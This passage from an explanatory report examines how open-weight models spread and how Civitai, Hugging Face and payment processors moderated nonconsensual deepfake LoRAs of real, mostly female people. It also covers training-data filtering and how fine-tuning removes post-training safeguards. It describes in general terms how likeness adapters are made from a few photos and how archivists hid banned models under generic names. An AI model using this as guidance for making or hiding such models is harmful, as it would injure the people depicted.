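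That would preserve the wording of the restrictions, but someone would still have to enforce them. Hosts sometimes do this by removing models that break their licences. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes this approach as creative but potentially unsustainable.

### What happens to the warnings?

A model card is a page that describes what a model is for, how its maker trained it and where it fails. Cards have become more common. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) found them for 32,111 of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022, about 43%. By 2025, Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of models.

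But Laufer and colleagues found that a derived model's card is on average about 5,000 characters shorter than its parent's, or roughly half the length. About 30% of derived models have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", which suggests that the training software wrote at least part of them. Automatic generation probably also explains some of the growth in coverage. Software can fill in a template more easily than it can explain how someone might misuse the model.

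A modified model's card can be shorter than the original's, as long as it links back to the original. The card for a watercolour adapter, for example, doesn't need to repeat everything about Stable Diffusion. But fine-tuning can create new risks that the original card can't describe. A model retrained to draw one real person needs a warning that the original model didn't.

The BigCode OpenRAIL-M licence, written for models that generate computer code, tries to deal with this directly. Pistilli and colleagues explain that it requires anyone who shares a modified version to document the changes and provide a card at least as good as the original. The rule is sensible, but "as good as" is hard to judge, and the same owner who would struggle to police harmful uses would also have to police the cards.

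The original warnings are also inadequate. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2024) screened 2,347 documents from GitHub and Hugging Face, including the cards of many of Hugging Face's most-downloaded models. The researchers used keywords to find discussions of ethics, set aside near-duplicates, and analysed 265 documents closely. These documents all mentioned ethics and came mostly from popular projects, so the typical card is probably worse than the ones they studied.

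About half of the 265 documents described risks in how the model behaves, but only 21% discussed deliberate misuse. The documents that raised a problem were often vague about it. For example, 38% of the mentions of biased output didn't specify the kind of bias. Gao and colleagues found that such statements work more as disclaimers than as information a developer could use.

The advice to people building on the models was no more specific. About 30% of the suggestions were to assess the risks of their own application, usually with no explanation of how. Another third were generic, such as taking "appropriate" measures. Only 22% included a particular technique, such as screening the model's inputs and outputs. Users of a child model may therefore not lose much when its card omits this advice.

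### Leaving things out of the training data

Licences and warnings are separate from a model's weights, so a copy can lose them without any change to the model. McDuff and colleagues suggest that because misuse is hard to track, developers may instead weaken a model's performance in certain areas. One way is to leave some material out of the training data, so that every copy starts with the same gap.

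Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, three months after the first public release. Before training it, the company used a classifier to remove images that were likely to be pornographic. The classifier also removed many harmless pictures of people, and the new model was worse at drawing people. Stability AI also replaced OpenAI's CLIP text encoder with another, which recognised fewer names of artists and celebrities.

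Users complained about all of these changes, and many saw them as censorship, although the artists were missing more because of the new encoder than because of the filter. Stability AI loosened the filter two weeks later, in version 2.1. Much of the community stayed with version 1.5 anyway, and the Stanford team used it to train most of its ControlNet models.

People who copied 2.0 also got the limit its filter imposed, which licences often fail to achieve. But they didn't have to use 2.0, and they already had an alternative that was better at drawing people, recognised more names and had a growing collection of add-ons. It's impossible to tell how many would have accepted the missing nudity if 2.0 had been better at everything else.

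*Deep Ignorance* (2025) provides a cleaner test of whether such a gap lasts, using language models. Researchers removed text about topics related to biological weapons from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, for as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

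This is one of the more encouraging results for anyone who wants to publish weights safely, but it has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or gave them a search tool. The researchers tested only one subject, on fairly small models. The method also has to be applied during the original training, so a hobbyist can't use it on a base model that somebody else has already trained.

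Filtering training data also may not work as well against the harms that image models cause. Restoring knowledge about biological weapons requires finding reliable technical text, while restoring a missing face takes only a few photographs and a method such as DreamBooth. Removing every celebrity from the training data therefore does little to prevent deepfake adapters, and it does nothing to protect a classmate who was never in the data.

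Filtering nudity out of the training data might help more, since a model needs many examples to learn a whole category of pictures well. But one developer with enough pictures and computing power, such as Pony Diffusion's maker, can teach the model that category and share the result with everyone. The filter would still delay people and raise their costs, especially for those who would have to do the training themselves.

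### Withhold the weights, or compare the risks?

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, argues that some highly capable models may be too risky to release openly, at least at first, because users can strip out the safeguards and nobody can recall the files. It suggests that developers could pursue many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as giving outside researchers controlled access.

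The best reply is that one developer's restraint achieves little if another developer soon releases something similar. About six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the largest version, two graduate students published a model of the same size. In 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A delay that short can help if people use it, for example to fix the software flaws that a new model is good at finding. It helps people who appear in fake nudes much less, because they have nothing equivalent to fix.

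However, that lag would probably grow if the companies that publish the best open models withheld their models too, though hobbyists would then have less to build on.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed instead judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it enables beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. They found that existing research was too limited to estimate this risk for many kinds of misuse.

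Their test gives sensible results for image models. In August 2022, the main alternative to Stable Diffusion was DALL·E 2, which refused uploads with realistic faces, so releasing Stable Diffusion's weights added considerable risk to people's privacy. Releasing another model of the same quality today would add far less, because anyone who wants to abuse one can already download Stable Diffusion 1.5.

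But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten successive releases each increase misuse by 5%. Every developer can truthfully call the added risk small, yet the ten releases together raise misuse by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed date would avoid this, though people would have to agree on the date.

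The comparison with closed models also has to include their safeguards. Closed models were already better than the open model GLM-5.2 at exploiting software flaws, so GLM-5.2 added little risk if judged by capability alone. But a company that runs a closed model can watch for attacks and block the attacker's account, which nobody can do to someone running GLM-5.2 on their own machines. The risk an open model adds therefore depends partly on how well closed services catch misuse, which outsiders have few ways to check.

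## How do the sites that host models moderate them?

A model host can't see what people do with a file after they download it, but it can refuse to store the file or make it harder to find. That makes hosts the closest thing these communities have to an authority. GitHub, Hugging Face and Civitai all had to work out their rules as they went along, and they first had to decide what they were judging.

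### Why is a model harder to judge than a picture?

A moderator can see what is in a picture by looking at it, but can't see what a file of weights will produce until somebody runs it. Gorwa and Veale explain that a model raises two kinds of problem, because it can contain content and is also a tool.

A model contains content in the sense that people can extract parts of its training data. GPT-J, an open language model from EleutherAI, has memorised at least 1% of its training data. If a model readily reproduces an illegal picture, a host could reasonably treat the model like a compressed file containing that picture. But a model can also produce things that were never in its training data, such as a real person's voice saying words that person never said. The host usually can't inspect the training data, and even a full copy wouldn't reveal every combination the model might produce.

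The same language model could help a researcher build a detector for abusive posts or help a troll write them. Gorwa and Veale describe three things a host could judge a model by: its maker's intention, misuse that has already happened, and what people could do with it. The maker's intention is the easiest to check, because the title and description often reveal it. Acting on actual misuse requires the host to follow events on other sites, and acting on possible misuse requires it to test the model or predict what people will try.

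GitHub moderated programs mostly by their apparent purpose. In 2018 it began requiring users to log in to view a well-known face-swapping program, but left it available. A year later it disabled copies of DeepNude, a program clearly made to replace the clothes in photographs of women with naked bodies. But several copies were on GitHub in autumn 2023.

Adapters make purpose harder to judge because users can combine them with other models. Suppose a man trains a LoRA adapter on 20 holiday photographs of a former colleague and uploads it with a fully clothed sample picture of her. Somebody else uploads a checkpoint that is good at drawing naked imaginary people. Neither file contains a sexual picture of her, but anyone who loads both can make one. If the host bans only sexual pictures of real people, it will catch that picture only if the user posts it on the site.

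### Hugging Face writes rules after an argument

When Hugging Face began hosting other people's models, it had no public terms of service. Its first terms, dated 31 May 2021, were brief. They prohibited misleading, unlawful or infringing content and let the company remove anything it found concerning. Staff could therefore remove almost anything, with very little guidance on how to decide.

In the summer of 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned GPT-J on over 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is notorious for far-right hate. He let the chatbot post on the board more than 30,000 times and uploaded the model to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. When a graduate student fed harmless tweets to the model's online demo, one reply was a single racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into a conspiracy theory about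 Jews.

Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote on the model's public discussion page that he didn't support the experiment. He was willing to keep the model up if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the demonstration and one-click deployment. These changes would have put off casual users but left the weights available to anyone who knew how to run them. The staff eventually blocked access altogether. One employee explained that they couldn't find a licence or an access check that would ensure people used the model only for research. One user, arguing that "a model is a tool," objected to the decision.

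Hugging Face's next content policy, in August 2022, set rules for what it called human content, such as comments. It promised public discussion of models and datasets but gave no principles for resolving disagreements about them. In June 2023 the company published a single list of restricted content for all of these. The list covered sexual content made for harassment or without the consent of the people in it, and any content published without the consent of the people it represented. Staff would also consider where a model came from, how its developers handled it and how people had used it.

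Gorwa and Veale point out that the list mixes several tests. Some items depend on what a model's maker designed it for, others on the harm it does, and several on what it "promotes", which could mean either. This vagueness lets moderators handle cases that nobody foresaw, but it also makes their decisions hard to predict or challenge.

Hugging Face can also restrict a model without removing it. It can turn off the model's demo, limit its visibility, or let the uploader require people to accept a licence and give contact details before downloading. The company didn't verify those details, and Gorwa and Veale suspect the requirement is closer to "friction theatre" than to real protection.

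### Xi Jinping won't sing

The 2023 policy also let Hugging Face remove anything that violated "an applicable License". That August it took down a model called XiJinPing Singing, which apparently let users generate any song in the Chinese leader's voice. Staff cited the licence of the voice-conversion software the model was built on, which prohibits its use for illegal, religious or political activities. They also removed a related app named after Winnie the Pooh, a character often used to mock Xi, but did not publish any request for its removal.

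Hugging Face at first hid the source of the request about the singing model. After journalists reported on an early version of Gorwa and Veale's paper, the company revealed more of the request and attributed it to the rightsholder. It is still unclear whether Chinese officials were involved in the request. GitHub had received similar requests in 2021, which openly cited Chinese law. It apparently refused to remove the projects worldwide.

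According to a 404 Media headline that Gorwa and Veale cite, Hugging Face left up singing models of Joe Biden. If those models used the same software, the ban on political activities also applied to them. The contrast suggests selective enforcement but doesn't prove it, because the rightsholder may have complained only about Xi.

Hugging Face accepts any licence an uploader chooses, including amateur ones with sweeping terms. Its staff can't look for violations of them all, so they will mostly act on those that somebody reports. A government or a company can report a violation more easily than a woman who doesn't know that a model of her exists. Gorwa and Veale recommend that hosts enforce only licences from an approved list and tell people what evidence to include in a complaint.

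### Civitai grows before it has rules

Civitai, based in Boise, Idaho, opened in late 2022 as a site for image models only. It attracted users mainly by showing large sample pictures with each model, so they could see what it did. On Hugging Face, they often had to download a file and try it.

Civitai started with almost no moderation. In January 2023, Reddit users advised it to publish a privacy policy and a copyright complaint form, and its account replied "solid idea". Its staff explained that they had copied their terms from an ordinary hosting site and that "none of us are lawyers." The staff could also be hostile to outsiders. When the artist SamDoesArts complained about a model that imitated his style, Civitai emailed him to announce a contest for the best imitation.

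Some of the pressure for better rules came from the community. One member of r/StableDiffusion complained that "horny teenage boys" had overrun Civitai and that some models produced girls who looked underage. They also worried that the site gave a bad impression of AI as a whole, much as the face-swapping developers had worried about their project's name.

By August 2023, Civitai had an estimated 25 to 30 million visits a month and reportedly fewer than ten employees. That year it raised about $5 million in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen had recently published a manifesto that listed "trust and safety" among the obstacles to innovation. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that the site had about 3 million registered users by November 2024.

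In mid-2023 Civitai published much fuller rules. It banned sexual violence, hateful material and sexual images of children, including drawn ones. It allowed pictures of real people, but not in sexual or suggestive contexts, and suggested a conservative high school's dress code as the standard. Amazon's image-recognition service screened every uploaded picture. If an uploader had marked a model as representing a real person or a minor, a human was supposed to review new pictures from it before they appeared on the site. Uploaders could avoid this review by leaving the model unmarked.

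Civitai's rule about real people had a bigger gap, because it covered the pictures on the site's pages but didn't clearly prohibit a model that could produce sexual pictures of a real person, as long as the sample pictures were decent. The uploader of one such model, made to depict an adult performer, openly explained that its training pictures were NSFW and that its results would tend to be too. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) compared Civitai's rule with Hugging Face's policy, which required the consent of anyone a model represented.

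In November 2023 Civitai extended its rules to pictures that people generated on the site but didn't post. Users could still download a model and generate banned pictures on their own computers. One user reported spending an hour saving every celebrity model on a list of favourites in case Civitai removed them. In April 2024 the company launched Vault, a paid feature that let users keep access to a model after its deletion from the main site.

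Civitai was stricter about photorealistic images of children, and evidently could enforce a rule when it chose to. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and removing five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make photorealistic minors, but they didn't search the private channels where people would be more likely to share them.

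### Paying strangers to make a likeness

Civitai users could tip the makers of models in a virtual currency called Buzz, which cost a dollar per thousand. They could also vote for models to appear in the site's image generator. The site ranked the most successful creators on leaderboards, including one for people who made models of celebrities.

In autumn 2023 Civitai added bounties. A user describes a model or picture, uploads some examples and offers Buzz, the site's virtual currency, and other users compete to supply it. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many of the first bounties targeted celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women, and that at least one targeted a private person with no significant presence online. An Instagram influencer targeted by another bounty said people had misused her image for years, but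 she had never thought of this happening.

Bounties make lack of skill less of an obstacle to abuse. The face-swapping project's leaders could turn away people who lacked the skill to use their program, but on Civitai, someone who didn't know how to train a LoRA could offer money to thousands of people who did.

Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025. About 60% asked for a LoRA, which the requester could keep using indefinitely. By the researchers' definition, 48% of all bounties were NSFW, and from around September 2024 these made up a majority each week. A language model flagged bounties that might involve real people, and a person checked them and confirmed 323. Of these, 290 involved women, 32 involved men and one involved a non-binary person.

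On some of these requests, Civitai displayed a notice telling users that they could make only work-safe, non-commercial pictures of a real person, and that the person could ask for the bounty's removal. The notice appeared on 85.6% of the 299 non-explicit requests but only 14 of the 24 explicit ones (58.3%), a group so small that a single request moves the percentage by about four points. Those 14 explicit requests stayed up even though they broke the rule displayed beside them.

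Other members occasionally objected. After commenters questioned the ethics of one request, the man who posted it said the woman in the pictures was his wife. A safety norm was working here, at least briefly, because the commenters spoke up for a third party and the requester felt he owed them an explanation. But nobody could check his answer, and the woman had no way to confirm it.

### Three ways of counting

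Researchers have measured Civitai's content in several ways, and their figures look more comparable than they are.

| | Wagner and Cetinic | Hawkins and colleagues | Ghosh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they counted | 40.6 million images and 231,252 models | Every model tagged "Celebrity", plus 15,349 models labelled by hand | 4,847 bounties |
| Latest data | January 2025 | December 2024 | January 2025 |
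| How they found real people | Civitai's "person of interest" flag | Uploaders' tags, or names and descriptions | A language model, then a human check |
| What counted as sexual or NSFW | Anything Civitai rated above PG | Models with sexual names | Pictures rated R or higher, or text asking for NSFW content |

Wagner and Cetinic found that the NSFW share of images posted on Civitai rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Their definition of NSFW includes PG-13 pictures, which may show only revealing clothes or some violence, so the 80% figure doesn't measure pornography alone.

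The NSFW share rose unevenly. It had passed 50% by February 2023, was down to 45% that August, then climbed to 81% by July 2024 and levelled off. The number of images grew from about 27,000 in the first month to 5.5 million in the last. Safe images multiplied 72-fold, but NSFW images multiplied about 400-fold, so safe images made up a much smaller part of the site by the end.

Wagner and Cetinic also ran an age and gender classifier on a sample of about 40,000 images. It detected roughly six female figures for every male one, and estimated the average age at 24 for females and 31 for males. About 85% of the images of women were rated above PG, compared with 74% of the images of men.

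They counted 33,804 adapters of real people, about 15% of all adapters. To identify these people, they extracted names from the file names and ran them through three language models. They kept a result only if at least two models gave the same name and country and all three gave the same gender. This identified 8,243 people, most often actors. Among the women, adult performers were the second-largest group. The method can identify only people with a public record, so it would miss a classmate or former colleague.

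Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which people had downloaded nearly 15 million times. Most of these models are probably also in Wagner and Cetinic's count, so the two counts shouldn't be added together. Some of the people depicted were barely famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. A guide on Civitai recommended only 20 to 30 pictures for training a LoRA, and according to an online tutorial, the process would take 15 minutes.

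The researchers read the names and descriptions of models on Civitai and Hugging Face that had Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names, leaving out those that were rarely downloaded. Over 2,000 were made to depict real people, and 96% of those people were women. Such models were much more common on Civitai. Among the Stable Diffusion models, they made up 11% on Civitai (799 of 7,119) and 0.3% on Hugging Face (11 of 3,872). Among the Flux models, they made up 35% on Civitai and 14% on Hugging Face.

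Hugging Face doesn't seem to have enforced its stricter rule very actively, so the rule may not explain the difference between the two sites. None of the model descriptions that Hawkins and colleagues examined mentioned consent, and nearly 200 models of real people were still on the site. The comparison is also uneven, since the Civitai sample contained only LoRAs and the Hugging Face sample included other types too. The rule may have discouraged some uploaders, or people who wanted to share celebrity models may have preferred a site with sample pictures, tips and a leaderboard for them.

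Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025. A year later, for *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) compiled the rules of seven hosts. They then searched those sites and CivArchive, an archive that publishes no rules, for image models advertised for anything that at least one host prohibited or restricted. They found 23,947. About 76% offered sexual content and 38% infringed intellectual property (some did both), and 935 models offered real people's likenesses. The total counts each version and copy separately and includes models that broke no rule on the site hosting them. It misses models whose makers did not openly advertise such uses.

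### How one site's tags got into the training data

The tools people use to make Civitai's models may account for some of what those models produce. To train a LoRA, the user needs a caption for every picture. Writing a hundred captions by hand is tedious, so most people use a program to write them.

Two kinds of program are commonly used to describe images. CLIP Interrogator writes a sentence, using a vocabulary of artists, media and art movements that contains no explicit sexual terms. The other kind is a tagger trained on Danbooru, a site where anime fans post pictures and label them in great detail. The tagger produces a list such as "1girl, red dress, white background". Danbooru has many sexually explicit tags and comparatively few for subjects such as nature or art history. Popular training programs, including kohya-ss's, came with these taggers built in, so people could use them without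 having visited Danbooru.

Users who want precise results from the finished LoRA type the same tags into the prompt, so they can describe bodies and poses in much more detail than landscapes.

Training programs often save the training captions in the finished model file. Wagner and Cetinic checked the 40,000 most downloaded models on Civitai for these records and could identify the captioning program for about 11,000. The captions of more than 70% of adapters matched Danbooru's vocabulary, and those of 14% matched CLIP Interrogator's. About half of the models with readable captions had at least one tag from Danbooru's "sex" category. About 5.6% had "loli" or "shota", which usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors, and 2.1% had "rape".

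These figures don't show that the tagger made the models more sexual, because an accurate tagger would use explicit tags if the training pictures were explicit. Explicit tags on innocent pictures would be stronger evidence, but the files contain only the captions, so nobody can check them against the images. A detailed sexual vocabulary can also help moderators. AI Horde's safety software uses a Danbooru tagger to recognise and block abusive images.

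Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most popular checkpoints the single-word prompts "woman" and "man", with the same settings and starting noise. The women in the images were mostly naked, while many of the men wore professional clothes. The original Stable Diffusion models were also biased, but less so. A single prompt for each sex is a very small test, but it suggests that some users get nudity without asking for it, and that some NSFW images on the site may have come from prompts that didn't ask for nudity.

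### Demand, rewards or inherited tools?

The simplest explanation for what Civitai became is that many users wanted sexual images. Data from Hugging Face, which has no Buzz or bounties, offer some support for this. In Hawkins and colleagues' sample, models with openly sexual names made up about 4% of the Hugging Face models but 10% of monthly downloads. Most deepfakes were also pornographic before Civitai existed. A host can still be responsible for how easily people can satisfy this demand, even if it didn't create it.

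Wagner and Cetinic put more emphasis on the platform's role. They argue that rewarding popular material encourages people to make more of it, which makes it seem normal and attracts still more. They cite a 2024 study of abusive models and images on Civitai by Wei, Zhu and colleagues, which found that NSFW images got more engagement than safe ones. Ghosh and colleagues report that the same study also found that creators of abusive material often became more prominent. This prominence would be a private reward, like the attention innovators enjoyed in the underground communities Ethan Mollick described.

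Money probably explains little. The "Celebrity" models in Hawkins and colleagues' data had received about 1.5 million Buzz in tips, worth roughly $1,500, or about four cents per model. Bounties may have paid better, but there were few of them. Ghosh and colleagues counted 2,936 requests for LoRAs, while Civitai had over 200,000 adapters. About 7% of the bounties were for real people, a smaller share than among adapters in general.

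Status is a more plausible reward. A person who wants pictures of a favourite actress needs only one LoRA, but one user had uploaded 975 celebrity models. Demand from other users alone doesn't explain so many either. Models of real people made up 18% of the hand-labelled Civitai sample but got only 12% of the downloads. Part of that gap may be because the celebrity models were newer and had had less time to collect downloads. Still, the leaderboard gave prolific uploaders a reason to continue even when few people wanted the next model.

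Inherited tools seem to explain the general drift towards sexual images better than they explain the models of real people. Only 42.6% of these models had Danbooru-style tags. Somebody also has to choose a particular woman and collect 20 pictures of her, and tagging software at most makes the rest of the job easier.

All three explanations are probably partly right, and they reinforce each other. Users who want explicit images reward the people who make them, and those makers build on checkpoints and captions that are already skewed toward explicit content. To measure how much each factor contributes, researchers would need to see one change while the others stayed the same, for example if Civitai had removed the leaderboard for half of its users.

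### Who was posting, and who did the labelling?

The rise in NSFW images could have happened without anyone changing their habits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the site's early users always post 40% NSFW images and a later group always posts 85%. If the later group grows until it posts nine-tenths of the images, the total reaches 80.5%:

0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 85% = 80.5%

In that case the site attracted different people, and there would be no evidence that it changed anyone's standards. A few users who generate pictures in bulk could have a similar effect, because the figures count images rather than people. Wagner and Cetinic's data include usernames, so a researcher could follow the early members and see whether their posts changed. This would still miss anything people generated but didn't share.

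Civitai's labels are another source of uncertainty. The site assigns them using Amazon's service, other classifiers it doesn't name, and human reviewers. Such classifiers wrongly flag pictures of women as explicit more often than pictures of men, which would exaggerate the gap between the two. If Civitai made its labelling stricter between 2023 and 2024, that would also explain some of the apparent rise.

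Ghosh and colleagues compared Civitai's labels with those of OpenAI's moderation tool and found that they agreed on 77% of bounties. Agreement rose to 84% when the researchers counted R-rated pictures as safe, so some of the disagreement was over partial nudity and other borderline material. The comparison shows that Civitai had a lower threshold than OpenAI for labeling content unsafe, but not whether that threshold changed over time.

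The NSFW label is also a poor guide to who gets hurt. An explicit drawing of an imaginary adult counts as NSFW although it depicts no real person, while a LoRA of a real woman counts as safe if its sample pictures show her clothed. Of the 323 bounties for real people, 299 counted as safe, so a moderator who looked only for explicit pictures would have missed them.

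## What did payment companies, the press and the law change?

Until spring 2025, Civitai let people share a model of almost any real person as long as the sample pictures contained nothing indecent. It dropped that policy within about a month, when it was losing its ability to take card payments. Many of the models remained available elsewhere. Most of the new laws cover pictures rather than the adapters people use to make them.

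### Four weeks at Civitai

A website that accepts cards depends on a payment processor, a company that handles the charges and can drop sites it considers risky. Civitai needed one to sell memberships and Buzz.

On 23 April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced new rules. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, the rules banned depictions of incest, self-harm, guns pointed at people, fetishes involving bodily excretions, and "mind-altered states" such as hypnosis. Models of real people could stay on the site, but they would be harder to find and would earn their makers nothing.

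That order is odd if the aim was to protect victims. A drawing of an imaginary adult in a diaper hurts nobody, whereas a man could use his own computer to combine an adapter of a real woman with one for a sex act. The order makes more sense if the processors judged Civitai by the pictures on its pages, since the samples for the woman's adapter would have shown her clothed. This is a guess, because Civitai's announcements didn't name the processor or list its demands.

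Civitai lost card payments despite the concessions. On 20 May, in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), it told users that its processor would stop handling them that Friday. It explained that some payment companies consider AI sites high-risk if users can post adult material, "even when it's legal and moderated". Civitai said it had enough money to last for months, urged people to stock up on Buzz and annual memberships, and promised to accept cryptocurrency and American bank transfers soon. The processor left on 22 May, a day early and without warning.

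The ban on depicting real people came the same day. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) bans all models and images of real people, famous or private, however innocent, including fan art of film characters played by an actor, such as Harrison Ford's Indiana Jones. Uploaders would have access to their files for a short time before Civitai removed them.

Civitai gave two reasons for the change. Specialist payment companies required it before they would continue negotiating, and it had to be finished that week. Civitai also said laws were getting stricter, citing the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had signed on 19 May, and the European Union's AI Act.

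The payment talks explain the timing and breadth of the ban better than the laws do. Neither law required anyone to delete non-sexual likenesses, such as a fully clothed Indiana Jones. The American act concerns intimate images and gave hosts a year to set up a removal process. The AI Act's main provision on deepfakes at that point was a duty to label them.

The press probably mattered too, though less directly. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow to the Nonconsensual*, credits the changes partly to reporting by 404 Media, the outlet he writes for. He has an interest in that conclusion, and Civitai's notices don't mention the coverage. But 404 Media had been describing since 2023 how people combined such models at home, which a payment processor's staff wouldn't have learned from Civitai's front page. Google and GitHub had also acted against the face-swapping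 project after press coverage.

### Should processors decide?

Users asked in the comments why Civitai didn't restore the old rules, since it had lost its payment processor despite the new ones. The company replied that specialist processors wouldn't begin talks without the new rules.

There is a good case against letting payment companies make these rules. Civitai lost its payment processor over adult content that it maintained was legal. If a legislature had banned some of that content, the ban would have needed a written definition that a court could review. Instead, users got categories like "mind-altered states", which could cover anything from a drugged victim to a stage hypnotist, and they couldn't appeal to a payment company whose name they didn't know.

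They couldn't easily take their models to a competitor either. In July 2025 another host, Tensor.Art, announced that it was "temporarily" restricting pornographic models and models of celebrities, also because of payment companies. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* calls those companies the "ultimate arbiter" of what people can easily put online.

The objections to payment companies having this power are weaker when the models depict real people. The women whose likenesses were on Civitai had as little say in its old rules as users had in the new ones. Civitai kept the models up through two years of critical reporting, then removed them within days in the hope of getting card payments back. Critics of the payment companies' power would need to explain who else would have got those models removed in 2025.

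The ban was still broader than it needed to be. Civitai deleted two models of Vladimir Putin, for example, which people might well have wanted for satire. A rule based on consent would have been narrower, and Civitai said it was working with other companies on ways to verify consent, so that some likeness models might return. But checking would be difficult. Maiberg points out that automated systems can't recognise someone who isn't well known, so an adapter of a private person could get through unless its uploader admitted that it depicted a real person.

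### Where the banned models went

People started copying Civitai's models a month before the site banned models of real people. Wang and colleagues found that a large number of models moved to CivArchive on 24 April, the day after the first new rules. CivArchive keeps a page about each model with links to copies on other sites, and mostly doesn't store the models itself.

Volunteers also organised an archiving project on Discord. It had over 100 members when Civitai announced the ban on real people, and hundreds by July. They didn't save everything, because Civitai made many models inaccessible sooner than the volunteers expected. One member said that "many thousands" could no longer be backed up.

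Much of what they did save went to Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how they hid the models there under names like "LORA" or "Test model", so that searching the site for an actress wouldn't find the model of her. A separate website served as the index. A user could enter a model's old name, its old Civitai address or its hash, and get sample pictures and a link to the copy. Somebody had also written a program that moved models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches.

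A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it stays the same if the file is renamed but changes if even one byte is altered. Wagner and Cetinic had recorded the hashes of Civitai's models for their research, and they gave 404 Media a spreadsheet of the models that had since disappeared. At least 50,000 of these were models of real people. The reporter looked up the hashes in the archivists' index and found more than 5,000 of these models on Hugging Face.

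That is up to a tenth of the deleted models. The true share that survived must be higher, because the reporter could find only copies that the index listed, and many people had downloaded models before the ban. But a private copy is much less useful to a stranger than a public page with sample pictures and a download button.

Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions. The outlet found that the company's content policy prohibited sexual content made without consent and various kinds of deception, but didn't explicitly prohibit models of real people. That reading is generous to Hugging Face, because its list of restricted content had since 2023 included anything published without the consent of the people it represented. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) cite later 404 Media reporting that some of the copies stayed up for nearly five months despite requests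 to remove them.

The delay is hard to excuse on technical grounds. The generic names would have fooled a moderator reading titles, but Hugging Face could have found the files using the same hashes the reporter used. The archivists could have avoided hash matching by altering each file slightly, though that would have broken their own index until they updated it. Civitai had acted quickly because it was losing its card payments. Hugging Face faced bad publicity but, as far as anyone has reported, no demands from a payment company.

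Later studies suggest that the archive became the normal way to find deleted models. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined the models that people shared in "nudification" discussions on 4chan, an anonymous forum. Of the links, 98.7% went to one public archive. Of the models shared through it, 99.6% had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai, and 63.0% had been deleted there at least once but could still be downloaded. The study concludes that hosts should focus on stopping harmful models before they are published, since deleting them afterwards achieves little.

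The 63% figure overstates how often deletion fails, because people have most reason to share an archive link when the original is gone, and a model that nobody saved wouldn't appear in the sample. Wang and colleagues started from the hosts instead, and found that 11.99% of the harmful-purpose models they collected up to May 2026 were still available through CivArchive after a ban elsewhere. Their paper isn't consistent about whether this is a share of all 23,947 models (about 2,900) or of the 8,318 on CivArchive (about 1,000).

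### What was left on Civitai

The ban immediately affected some of the people it targeted. In a Telegram channel for making non-consensual pornography, members urged each other to download what they could and complained that models were already gone. One prolific creator wrote that the removals "really affect me". Maiberg expected the setback to be temporary because the models' makers could upload them elsewhere.

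Civitai itself did not remove everything. It had banned bounties for depictions of real people in August 2024, nine months before the general ban, but Ghosh and colleagues reported in January 2026 that some of the old requests, including explicit ones, were still on the site. They didn't count them, and an old request is less useful than a working adapter, since the resulting file may be gone. But deleting old requests would have been relatively easy. The most active fifth of the users who asked for real people had posted about 56% of those requests, so checking a few dozen accounts would have found most of them.

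Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 "Celebrity" models on Civitai before the ban, and no later count is directly comparable. Wang and colleagues found 935 likeness models across eight sites, but they searched with only ten keywords for each type of harm and wouldn't have found an adapter called "Test model". The lower figure is consistent with a large fall in open advertising, but it doesn't show how many such adapters people still have or use.

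Civitai eventually dealt with the payment companies by splitting into two sites. In October 2025, it relaunched Civitai Green, a version without adult content, as a separate site with its own currency and card payments (Civitai, 2025). People who wanted to generate adult pictures on the main site had to use a particular type of Buzz. In April 2026, the main address, civitai.com, became the site without adult content, and the adult material moved to civitai.red, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*. The adult site takes only cryptocurrency, according to *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, a marketing page from Sogni, a competitor.

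Payment pressure got models of real people removed from the largest site for sharing them, while adult pictures of imaginary people only lost card payments and moved to a new web address. If the priority is protecting strangers, it is better that models of real people faced the stricter limit, though Civitai did not start out that way.

### Whom the new laws bind

Payment companies can influence only businesses that need them. A criminal law can apply to a man who never pays for anything. The main laws, however, bind different people:

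| Who is bound | Law | Main rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who share images | UK Online Safety Act | No sharing intimate images without consent, including fakes | January 2024 |
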